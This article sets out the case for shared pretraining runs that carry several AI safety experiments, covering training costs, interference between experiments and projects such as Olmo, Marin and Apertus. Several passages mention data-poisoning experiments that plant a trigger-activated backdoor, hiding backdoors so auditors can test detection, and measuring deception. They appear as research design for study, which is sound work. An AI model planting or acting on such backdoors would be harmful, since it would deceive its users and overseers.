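# Shared pretraining runs as a scientific instrument for AI safety research

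## What pretraining is and what a shared run would be

In a shared pretraining run, a proposed research method, several teams would put their experiments into the training of one large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They would split the cost, roughly as instrument teams share a space probe. The method would mostly serve AI safety research, which studies how AI systems come to behave in harmful or unintended ways and how to prevent it. Most researchers outside the large companies cannot afford to train a language model from scratch, so they study finished models and can seldom test which part of the training data caused the behaviour they find.

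### How a language model is made

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. It uses billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for every possible next token. The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program feeds the model passages of text, mostly from web pages, totaling hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. The program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

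The result is a base model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes base models as generally not yet suited to practical applications. This is because a base model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers fine-tune it on example conversations, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the good attempts.

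Most developers now add midtraining between pretraining and post-training, a shorter stage that uses selected, higher-quality data and often longer documents. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the term has no agreed definition and reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between the two, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, that mixes specialised material such as code and mathematics into general text.

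Olmo 3, a model family from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), shows how training is divided among the stages. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Midtraining consisted of two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, which the team then merged. The team used a further 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents. Together, these later stages of base training used about a twentieth as many tokens as pretraining. The whole process took about 56 days on up to 1,024 H100s, a common type of AI chip, and about nine of those days were spent on post-training.

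During training the team saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. A researcher who has a checkpoint can measure the model at that point in training or resume training from there with different data, which is called continual pretraining. Whether outsiders get the checkpoints depends on the kind of release. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights, but its pretraining data and base model remain private. Olmo 3 is fully open, meaning that Ai2 released the weights, data, code, logs and checkpoints. Researchers can probe and fine-tune both kinds of model. If the model is fully open, they can also look up what it was trained on and rerun a stage of training with one thing changed.

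### Observation and intervention

Looking up the training data does not by itself establish the cause of a model's behaviour. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If a finished model can recite a sentence word for word, it may have memorised it because the sentence is simple or because the corpus contained many copies. Counting the copies does not show which explanation is right, since people may well copy simple, formulaic sentences most.

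Researchers can test whether repetition causes memorisation by randomly varying how often a text appears in the training data. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times and then trained models on the data. Simple texts were as likely as difficult ones to appear 256 times, so on average a difference in memorisation between the groups must come from the repetition. The texts with zero copies show how well the model predicts such material without having been trained on it.

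This is a pretraining intervention, a deliberate change to the data or method of pretraining made in order to measure its effect. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the quantity that such an experiment estimates as

τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the training recipe (architecture, data, random seeds and everything else the developer controls), a is the change, and y is the outcome, such as a score on a test of honesty. The effect τ is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it, under the same recipe.

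Someone comparing released models almost never has a pair that differs in only one way, so the effects of the differences are hard to separate. Statisticians call this problem confounding, and König and colleagues give calendar time as an example. Newer model families need much less computing to reach a given benchmark score. Better architecture could explain this, but over the same years developers also shifted their training data towards the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. It is impossible to tell from the released models alone how much each change contributed.

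Observational studies can still be useful, and they can use large models that somebody else has paid for. Occasionally a developer's arbitrary choice approximates random assignment. König and colleagues cite a study of tokenisation that compared word fragments just above and just below the frequency cutoff for a model's vocabulary, since which side a borderline fragment fell on was close to chance. But researchers can't arrange such accidents and have no reason to expect one for each question about safety.

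A recent experiment on an earlier Ai2 model shows how easily an uncontrolled comparison misleads. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran the official 50-billion-token midtraining stage of Olmo 2 1B to measure what seeing a document once does to a model. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents, added a randomly chosen one from each pair to the training data, and used Ai2's released run as the control. The added scientific papers became more predictable than their held-out partners. But the held-out papers also became more predictable than they were under the control model, by nearly twice the effect of insertion, because the new model had seen more scientific papers in general. Comparing the two models only on the added papers would have made the whole change look like memory of individual documents. The experiment depended on Ai2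 having published the starting checkpoint, the data and the means to reconstruct the exact order in which the model received it.

### What a run costs

Researchers measure the computing in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A rule of thumb, which *Hugging Carbon* (2026) traces to a 2020 study of scaling by OpenAI, gives the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six is the number of operations per parameter per token, as *MoRE* (2026) explains. Making a prediction takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the error takes four more, two to pass the error signal back through the layer and two to calculate how its weights should change.

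"Active" matters because many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their parts, so their stored size overstates the compute they use. Stored size can also understate compute, because some designs pass a token through the same layers several times. For those designs, *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) counts the layers again at every pass.

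For a worked case, take the models that Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained to find out whether text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, and the basic recipe was 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

Tice and colleagues estimate that each run takes about 20,000 H100-hours. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, a run costs about $40,000. By the same rule, pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 10²⁴ FLOP, some 46 times as much compute as one of those runs. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the model's full 56 days cost $2.75 million.

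Some research grants could cover a single run at forty thousand dollars, but an experiment needs at least a treated model and a control, and Tice and colleagues compared four versions. Ai2 also estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work, which would make the total cost more than five times that of the final model. A group also needs engineers who can keep hundreds of chips working together for weeks. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) adds that the expected insight from a project that studies one aspect of a model's behaviour may not justify training a general-purpose model for it.

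### The proposal

A shared facility would spread those costs over many projects. An organisation with a computing budget would announce, some months ahead, that it will train models of several sizes, perhaps one, seven and thirty billion parameters, on fixed dates. It would publish the basic recipe and call for experiments. A research team would respond by proposing a payload, which is an experiment to include in the run. The payload might be a set of documents to insert, together with the measurements the team plans to make afterwards. An allocation committee of researchers would rank the proposals.

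The chosen teams would then have to agree with the facility on how much of the training data each payload takes up, when it appears in the run, and which payloads to keep apart because one might change another's outcome (interference). One technical team would assemble the corpus, train the models and record what went in and when. At the end, it would release the weights, data and checkpoints to everyone, including researchers who had no payload in the run. Training models of several sizes would let each team see whether its payload's effect grows or fades as models get larger.

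If a facility set aside 2% of a 550-billion-token run for experiments, the teams would have to negotiate how to divide 11 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic stories and articles to the training data for each of their altered models, so two experiments of that kind would fill the space. Wei and colleagues inserted only 80 million tokens, including copies, so the same space would hold more than a hundred such sets. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on data from which they had removed most discussion of AI, using a filter that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. An experiment like that would need its own run, because in a shared run it would change the corpus for every other team.

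The facility would also have to budget for controls. An experiment on memorisation can have its control inside the run, because it involves thousands of separate texts and a random half of them can be left out. A general disposition, such as a readiness to deceive, gives only one result per model. To measure how a payload changed that disposition, the facility would have to train a second model without the payload, which would double the computing if the second run were full length.

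As of December 2026, no facility of this kind appears to be operating. The closest published statement of the idea comes from Bordt and Pawelczyk, who placed ten experiments in a single training run and remark that researchers can pool their resources in shared runs. They do not discuss who would choose the experiments or pay for the computing. They observe that experiments are strikingly rare even in open training runs, and suspect this is because developers worry about harming the model.

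Several existing projects share other things, such as trained models or hardware. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announces a new computing cluster, part of a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia. Ai2 trains the models there, and other researchers build on what it releases. Ai2 plans to consult scientists about what they need, but the plan includes no procedure for adding their experiments to a run before it starts. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes community runs that pool hardware. Contributors connect home graphics cards and rented machines over the internet to train one model. The most recent run, of a 13-billion-parameter model in September 2026, was a test of the system itself.

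People who want more public research on pretraining disagree about whether to fund a shared run. Supporters argue that pooling resources would give many teams controlled experiments larger than any of them could pay for alone. Others would fund an open laboratory such as Marin, which trains models in public, documents its experiments and mistakes as they happen, and invites anyone to contribute. A third group would start from existing models. Geodesic Research, the nonprofit behind *Alignment Pretraining*, is moving from full pretraining runs to this approach because midtraining proved sufficient for its purposes and lets it work on larger models. Some think the important questions can be answered only at the scale of the most capable models, either inside the companies that build them or in a public laboratory like the AI "telescope" proposed by Pierre Baldi of the University of California,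 Irvine, which would probably cost over $100 billion.

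## The case for pooling money in one run that carries many experiments

Supporters of a shared run argue first that few research questions justify training a new model. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and together the experiments took up 1.8% of the training data. For one, they added texts about invented but realistic entities, and for another, school-level mathematics problems. For a third, they added poisoned documents that taught the model to repeat the text of its prompt whenever it encountered a trigger string. The smallest experiment needed 19 million tokens and the largest 1.5 billion.

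Results from one run are also easier to compare. Papers on the same question tend to use different models, corpora and sizes, any of which may explain why their results disagree. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared two ways of marking a text so that an auditor can later tell whether a model trained on it. One adds random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, and the other plants a string containing a rare token. When the model had seen each marked text only once, the noise left the clearer trace. Both marks were in the same model, so a difference between models cannot explain the result.

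Researchers can also use a model they did not pay for. Bordt and Pawelczyk needed no control run of their own, because Ai2 had already released Olmo 2 1B, which serves as the same model without the experiments. Tice and colleagues likewise built their control on a checkpoint from an earlier project, *Deep Ignorance*. Companies sometimes release useful checkpoints too. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes releasing one from 10 trillion tokens into a 17-trillion-token run, before the company had added any example conversations. A shared facility's release would also contain the randomised payloads, which can have uses their designers did not plan. Wei and colleagues inserted texts to study memorisation, and researchers now also use the resulting models to test "unlearning" methods, which try to remove a piece of knowledge from a finished model.

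The last argument is that researchers would not need a company's permission to run an experiment. A company decides which data and checkpoints outsiders get, and it has little reason to include an experiment that might damage a product or produce an embarrassing result. A facility that answered to researchers could run the experiment and publish the result, whatever it was. Its independence would still be limited by its need for a chip supplier. Wei and colleagues trained on Nvidia's cloud service, and the open laboratory Marin uses Google's chips.

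### From the call to the release

Existing projects offer working methods for most steps of a shared run. For example, a team might want to know how many descriptions of a safety test a model must read before it recognises the test. Its proposal would have to show that the experiment was large enough to detect an effect. Wei and colleagues calculated that they needed more than 1,000 texts each for zero copies and one copy. At 256 copies they used about a tenth as many, because strongly memorised texts give steadier results and each extra text takes up 256 places in the data.

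Once the committee had chosen the payloads, the technical team would test them briefly on an existing checkpoint for clashes, then assign each one a slot in the schedule. The timing matters a good deal. Wei and colleagues trained six models with one billion parameters in which the inserted texts appeared during only part of training. Texts confined to the first quarter had faded by the end, while the model remembered texts from the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run. Any team that wanted a lasting effect would ask for a late slot, and the committee would have to ration them.

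The technical team next has to search the corpus for matches to its own documents, because any copies already on the web would make its count of copies wrong. Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 documents for this reason, less than 0.002% of the total. They then inserted each text between two ordinary documents, with at most one inserted text per training sequence, and made sure that no text was split.

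Training could be the shortest part of the project. A run of 20,000 H100-hours, the figure for each of Tice and colleagues' models, would take a little over three days on 256 chips. Some payloads could be adjusted during training according to what the model had learned. Every 1,000 training steps, Bordt and Pawelczyk's program tested the model on the invented facts and changed how often they would appear from then on. Only someone who can change the data during the run can do this kind of experiment.

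At the end, the facility would publish a list of every inserted text and its number of copies, as Wei and colleagues did. The list would also have to include the texts the facility had held back, because nobody else could repeat the comparison without them.

### What published runs would cost today

Estimates of the hourly price of renting an H100 differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for completed rentals on October 16, 2026, and a median advertised rate of $3.53 that week. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an undated figure of $2.82, which combines prices from many cloud providers with a survey of contracts. The calculations here use the completed-rental price. It is higher than the $2 that Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3, and it raises the cost of one of Tice and colleagues' models from $40,000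 to about $55,000.

Few projects publish their chip-hours, so most of the hours in the table below are estimates. Tice and colleagues used 20,000 H100-hours for 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1.14 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour, and the table uses that rate for the other runs. Two of these runs are from Marin, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 12.75 trillion tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model on about 6.4 trillion, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) for the larger model. The biggest run, described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), trained a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token.

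| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and Pawelczyk, ten experiments | 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1,660 | $4,500 |
| Tice and colleagues, one model | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 20,000 (reported) | $55,000 |
| Marin 8B | 8 billion | 12.75 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ | 540,000 | $1.5 million |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.08 million | $3.0 million |
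| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.16 million | $3.2 million |

By the same arithmetic, a model with 9 billion parameters would cost about $1.3 million to train on 10 trillion tokens. A model with 23 billion active parameters would cost about $6 million to train on 18 trillion tokens.

These figures are rough and could easily be off by about a fifth. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the method gives 980,000 chip-hours of base training, while Ai2's 47 days on up to 1,024 chips come to at most 1.16 million. The Marin rows are equivalents, because Marin trained on Google's chips. The Trinity row is probably too low, because when a very large mixture-of-experts model is split across chips, they lose time passing data to each other.

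The table also covers only the run that worked. Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 hours on A100s, an older chip. At the speeds they measured with their final setup, training the 21 models they describe would take roughly 126,000 of those hours. The rest, more than a third, presumably went to trials and slower early runs. Each group that trains alone has to do this preliminary work itself, while the facility would do it once for everyone in a shared run.

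The same is true of labour. By June 2025 the Marin team had one full-time research engineer, with some help from PhD students. According to the Google Open Source Blog, one researcher kept the 32-billion-parameter run going all summer on machines that could be taken away at short notice, and changed the model's architecture partway through. That is a very small staff for a $3 million run, but ten groups training separately would need ten people able to do this work, and there may be fewer such people than groups with a good question.

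### Eleven runs or two

Suppose ten teams each want to test one change to the training data. Separately, they need ten altered models and one unaltered baseline, eleven runs in all. If all ten changes go into the same model, they need that model and the baseline. For n experiments the number of runs falls from n + 1 to 2, which is a saving of

1 − 2 / (n + 1)

or 82% when n is ten. At the size Tice and colleagues used, the bill falls from about $600,000 to $110,000, and each team's share from $60,000 to $11,000. At the size of Trinity Large it falls from $35 million to $6.4 million. Where someone has already released a suitable baseline, as Ai2 had for Bordt and Pawelczyk, the comparison is ten runs against one.

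All this rests on the assumption that the experiments do not interfere. Bordt and Pawelczyk define it as follows. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a model that carries the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if

Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of the others. In other words, a team would get the same result, apart from chance, whether its payload travelled alone or in any company. Only then can the team subtract the baseline's outcome from the shared model's and call the difference the effect of its own payload. Tests on small models have found little interference so far, but Bordt and Pawelczyk themselves advise care when two experiments target similar behaviour, and safety teams may often want to do just that.

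Each experiment that can't share a model adds a run. If three of the ten need their own models, the total is five runs: the baseline, one shared model carrying seven experiments, and three separate models. The saving drops to 55%, which is still large. A programme made up mostly of filtering experiments would save almost nothing, because filtering changes the corpus for every experiment in the run.

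The calculation has a weakness even when the experiments don't interfere with one another. It compares the shared run with eleven separate runs *of the same size*, which the teams would probably never have paid for. A memorisation researcher with a small grant would train a small model. Eleven runs like Bordt and Pawelczyk's cost about $50,000, less than half the price of the shared pair at 6.9 billion parameters, so the shared run is the more expensive option for teams whose question a small model can answer. Pooling gives teams a larger model, and the value of that depends on how much the answers change as models grow.

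### If training keeps getting cheaper

Sceptics can reply that groups need only wait for training to get cheaper. Magic, a company that develops coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computing. The run cost about $0.5 million. A run ten times larger cost about $4 million and outperformed every publicly available open base model at predicting text that none of them should have seen. Magic estimates that reaching that level with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million. If gains like these spread, a university department could one day pay for a run that only a consortium can afford now.

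The gain varies by subject, though. Against the same DeepSeek model, Magic's multiplier is about 120 on computer science papers and 21 on mathematics papers. The company chose data that favoured software and AI research over subjects such as local news. Part of the saving therefore comes from the choice of data, and a facility that needed an ordinary mixture of web text could not count on the full saving. The recipe was also hard to find. Magic's first attempts at scaling up kept failing, and its progress since late 2024 came from tens of separate changes. Other groups benefit only if they can learn what those changes were.

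The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. On-demand machines, which a group would want for a two-week run, had sold out. This favours a pooled buyer, which could fill a one-year contract with scheduled runs and pay the deposit such contracts usually require.

Eleven runs will still cost five and a half times as much as two if prices fall a long way, but the saving will matter only for larger models. A run with 1.5 billion parameters costs $4,500, so money is already a poor reason to share it. If costs fell tenfold, the 6.9-billion-parameter run would cost $5,500, and money would be a poor reason to share that one too. A facility would have to keep moving up to models that its users could not train alone. If it bought its hardware and fixed its model sizes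 for ten years, it would probably be obsolete well before the end.

### Earlier calls for shared computing

People concerned with AI safety have proposed sharing computing power before, usually as a cluster rather than a training run. *Just Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sketches a nonprofit that would raise billions of dollars, buy the newest chips and give academics and charities time on them. Its author hoped this would let good researchers work on socially useful AI without joining one of the large companies. The purchases would also slow those companies a little by leaving them fewer chips to buy.

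Commenters asked why one organisation should both run a data centre and judge grant applications, and why researchers would prefer its chips to money, which they could spend on any cloud or on something else. One possible answer was that computing might be underpriced, so buying early would pay off. Rental prices later rose, which gives that answer some support, at least over a few months. But the author conceded that running a data centre would probably be far too much overhead. An earlier suggestion for a cluster outside the universities had drawn similar advice to rent the machines and fund the researchers. The post was a call for founders, and no organisation seems to have come of it.

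Another commenter pointed out that donors would rather support their favourite research than a mixture. The author replied that most large donors lack the time or expertise to vet projects and would gladly leave that to someone else. The problem would be harder for a shared run, because a donor who cared only about deception could sponsor a payload on deception, but that payload would be useless unless someone also paid for the model that carries it.

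The advice to hand out money instead is much less persuasive for a training run than for a cluster. Researchers can divide a cluster's hours among themselves, and even a small share is useful. One team's share of the pooled bill, $11,000, buys about 4,000 H100-hours at current prices. That is plenty for many fine-tuning experiments, but only a fifth of what one of Tice and colleagues' runs used. Ten teams with grants of that size could not train even one such model unless some of them pooled their money.

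## The case for an open laboratory that trains models in public

An open laboratory would put the money into one permanent team instead of a schedule of shared runs. The team would train models, publish the data, code, checkpoints and logs, and take suggestions from anyone, but decide for itself what went into each run. Outside researchers would study the results. Marin works this way, and Ai2 does something similar, though it shows most of its work at release rather than during training.

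Supporters can point out that a shared run can carry only a limited number of payloads, while any number of people can use a fully open model. Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, lists uses researchers make of Ai2's models, including tracing behaviour back to pretraining data, studying how a model gains and loses knowledge during training, developing new architectures and measuring the effects of fine-tuning. Researchers could pursue these projects without a committee having to foresee each one and give it a slot.

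Publishing the whole process also saves other groups from repeating mistakes. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, want "open" to cover the entire scientific process behind a model. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports a problem that a paper about the finished model might well have left out. In a small test model, one way of training the embedding (the table that turns each token into numbers) looked fine at first. Its largest gradient spike, a sudden jump in the size of the corrections, was about six times the median. When the team raised the embedding's learning rate by a fifth, the largest spike reached about sixty times the median.

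There is also a practical argument for a single team. Before the launch, Dial worried most about faults that nobody had thought of. One such fault made the values in the model's last layer collapse about once in 10,000 steps, in about one run in ten. The team found it by using the hardware as heavily as possible in the month before launch and looking through many plots by hand. If ten outside groups had also put documents into the data, the team would have had ten more possible causes to rule out whenever a plot looked odd.

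### What earlier projects let outsiders do

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an attempt to build a public replication of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe a group that ran entirely on a public chat server and had no formal membership. Someone with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers. Once the project had a clear scope, its members could ask for time on the group's donated computers. The group's GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest publicly available English language model when it was released. Some people with little background in computer science became core contributors or led projects within weeks.

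So an outsider could do almost anything, even start a new model, if enough other people wanted to help. But some volunteers lost interest, delivered late or did not deliver at all. Phang and colleagues also worried that better-funded groups could take ideas from the public discussion and publish them first, though they accepted this risk as a consequence of working in the open. Another worry was that nobody could screen every conversation for dangerous information.

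Both risks would be more awkward for some safety experiments. A team that wanted to hide a backdoor in a model, to see whether auditors could find it, could hardly discuss the trigger on a public server beforehand. Public descriptions of a safety test can also end up in the web text that later models are trained on. A laboratory could partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the documents before training and the documents themselves afterwards. The fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed them. The laboratory would still have to keep that part of the data private during the run.

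EleutherAI's Pythia, released in April 2023, gave outsiders less say but better material for research. It was a suite of models of different sizes, trained on the same data in the same order, with checkpoints from throughout training. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, researchers used it to study how models memorise text and develop new abilities. They could not change the original runs, but they could resume one from a checkpoint with different data. Pythia's developers did this for the last part of training, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias than the originals, which served as controls.

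The BigScience collaboration let many people shape one very large training run, BLOOM, before it started. Hundreds of researchers split into working groups on topics such as data, architecture and evaluation, and BigScience trained the 176-billion-parameter model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates the release to July 2022 and calls BLOOM a community-driven training run. However, Phang and colleagues note that BigScience worked in an invitation-only chat group that outsiders could not read. Members had far more influence over BLOOM's training than Pythia's users had over Pythia's, but everyone else had to wait for the release.

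Of these projects, BLOOM came closest to a shared run in the number of people who helped plan it. But its working groups were all trying to improve the same model, while a team with a payload wants to know what its own documents do to the model and may not care how well the model performs otherwise.

### Public models in Switzerland and the European Union

Governments have since also paid for open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Its introduction cites a Swiss public consortium as a better example because the consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

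That model, Apertus, also included an experiment. Its developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, a controlled number of times to measure how repetition affects memorisation. Wei and colleagues used the same design in *Hubble*, but Apertus was a model that people were meant to use. This makes it a useful precedent for anyone trying to persuade a public laboratory to include an experiment in a training run, although the Apertus developers were experimenting on their own model and did not have to choose among outside proposals.

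OpenEuroLLM, a partly EU-funded consortium of European universities, companies and computing centres, released its first official model in December 2026. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes a base model trained on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The training text covers 35 languages, though English, mathematics and code make up 80% of it. Outsiders can download the weights, intermediate checkpoints, code, training logs and evaluation results.

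The consortium has released the text for the main phase of training but is still packing the text for annealing, the final phase, in which the learning rate falls towards zero. An outside group can therefore rerun a piece of the main phase with one thing changed, but cannot yet do the same for the end of training. This gap matters for safety work because Wei and colleagues found that models remember text from the last quarter of training best. However, Prelude has had no alignment training or safety filtering, which makes it a cleaner starting point than a finished assistant for studying what pretraining alone produces.

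OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists a larger run, of 32 billion parameters, among the project's planned stages, and commits the project to community involvement as part of being "truly open". If that involvement extended to the training data, it could include a call for payloads. The project's stated goals are mostly about languages, access and compliance with European rules, so safety researchers would have to make the case for such a call themselves.

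### Has Ai2 stopped training from scratch?

Ai2's Olmo series has been the most dependable source of fully open models. Lambert dates the first Olmo to February 2024, Olmo 2 to November 2024 and Olmo 3 to November 2025. Ai2 says independent researchers have used its open releases to find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of a model's reasoning and cases where models reuse human-written text.

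On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five fully open base models that it had pretrained from scratch and presented as bringing Pythia's approach to a newer generation. Some researchers had said in June that Ai2's series of models trained from scratch had ended, which was at least an overstatement. However, the largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, while the larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion. Olmo 3 was still the most recent model when Lambert listed the key fully open models for research in October 2026.

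Ai2 may train large models again. In October it announced Olmo-core 3, training software for large mixture-of-experts models, and it would be a little strange to write such software and then train nothing larger than Olmicro. Its publicly funded cluster has also been coming online. Under the award that funds the cluster, Ai2 is to develop open models that build on Olmo, according to its *NSF OMAI*. Still, a research group planning a project in December 2026 could not know when the next large Olmo would arrive, or whether its design would resemble the last one.

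A change of architecture can disrupt a line of research. Four-fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, which means they carry a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Ai2 had good reasons for this, including lower memory use on long texts. But a group that had spent two years working out how Olmo 3 stores some piece of knowledge would have to check how much of that work still applied.

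Staff also leave. Lambert, who helped build Olmo, describes his time at the institute in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. A released model remains available because nobody can take back the copies, but outsiders lose the chance to ask for the next one, or to ask the people who know why the last one turned out as it did. This is an argument for funding more than one laboratory, and also against a shared facility that has a single sponsor or depends on a handful of engineers.

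Ai2's *Olmicro* collection may be more useful for experiments than its size suggests. Ai2 is releasing 1,707 checkpoints along with the full training state, meaning the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, so a researcher can resume training much as if it had never stopped. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, or some 190 GPU-hours. A university group could train its own altered version from scratch and use Ai2's as the control. The largest model takes about a week on sixteen such machines, or roughly 21,500 GPU-hours, which is more than most groups could devote to one comparison.

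### Who decides what enters a Marin run

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024, and it became public in May 2025. All its full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a nonprofit that aims to bring the most advanced AI within reach of universities. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the full-time staff grew from one person to ten after the project joined Open Athena.

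Marin handles research much as an open-source software project handles bugs. Each experiment has an issue, a public discussion page on the code-hosting site GitHub. Marin's guidelines define an experiment as a test of a hypothesis, and say it should come with enough background for someone who has built language models elsewhere to follow it. Contributors post the results in the issue whether or not the idea worked. Marin invites anyone to try a new architecture, training algorithm, dataset or evaluation.

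Outsiders can also comment while a large model is training. About 70,000 steps into Marin's 32-billion-parameter run, the team had seen many more loss spikes (sudden jumps in prediction error) than in its earlier 8-billion-parameter model. According to Marin's retrospective, some people thought the run was doomed, while others were less sure or thought the spikes looked acceptable. Public comment gave the staff more opinions than they could have found in the office, but they still had to decide which was right, and they eventually changed the architecture.

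The largest run began in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computing. The team had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips and a December deadline. The nonprofit Open Athena expected pretraining to finish on December 1 (*Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026), but it finished on November 5, after 18 trillion tokens.

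Hall names two team members who chose what went into the run. Larry Dial led the architecture and training recipe work and wrote the final specification. Will Held found most of the source data, about 20 trillion tokens, and ran the experiments that determined the final mixture. Anyone could read the plan on GitHub and object to it, but no outside panel ranked proposals for what to include in the data.

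Dial lists three goals for the run. The first was to produce the best possible model by December. The second was to show that Marin could train a large mixture-of-experts model stably and predictably, so the team published a forecast of the result before launch. The third was to provide a base for later work on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Two earlier models had trained without any loss spikes, so a design that departed far from theirs needed a large enough advantage to justify giving up that evidence of stability.

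Given these goals, the team has little reason to include an outside payload. It would not improve the model, it might disturb the forecast, and someone would have to check it during the busiest weeks of the year. Neither this run nor any earlier Marin run appears to have included an outside safety experiment. A small team with a deadline could be expected to leave one out even if it had no hostility to safety research. Marin's earlier priorities were similar. The model card for its 32-billion-parameter model, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, includes a warning that the model had no safety tuning or evaluation.

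Marin released Snowball, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, in October 2026, about seventeen months after the project went public. Feuer (2026) notes in *Post-Training in the Open* that this was the first time researchers from outside Open Athena and Stanford had made substantial contributions. The three he names all worked on post-training. Harshit Varma of the University of California, Berkeley, developed a fine-tuning method that made the model better at using a computer terminal. Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre trained it to correct its mistakes. Donghyun Lee, also of Berkeley, worked on the reinforcement learning software and on a version of the model specialised for coding.

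One likely reason is that post-training can be divided up. Feuer reports that Marin made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, each with its own data and design decisions, and that the release came from a family tree of fourteen of them. If a contributor's version turns out badly, the team can leave it out. A pretraining run has no spare copies, so the staff must trust a contribution before they know what it does. An open invitation therefore lets outsiders contribute much more to post-training than to pretraining, even when the rules are the same for both.

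As of early December 2026, Marin does not appear to have released the weights of the finished 535-billion-parameter model. A release seems likely, because Open Athena lists weights, checkpoints, data recipes and code among what the project provides, and Snowball is already available. Until then, outsiders can study the run's logs and recipe but cannot test how the model behaves.

### Watching one run does not isolate a cause

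Open Athena wants science to have AI that can be "understood, inspected, and perturbed". Marin's openness helps a great deal with inspection, but perturbation is harder because a single run has no control.

The unusually complete record of the 535-billion-parameter run illustrates the difficulty. Dial's plot of the run marks an update to the data mixture, a later second phase of the mixture, two increases in the length of the documents the model could handle, and a change in how the chips exchanged tokens. The learning rate also fell steadily from soon after the start to 5% of its peak. Suppose a researcher tests checkpoints from before and after the data update and finds that the later ones deceive more often. The new data may be the cause, but the later checkpoints were also trained on more text, at a lower learning rate, and a model might become better at deceiving simply because it has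 become better at most things.

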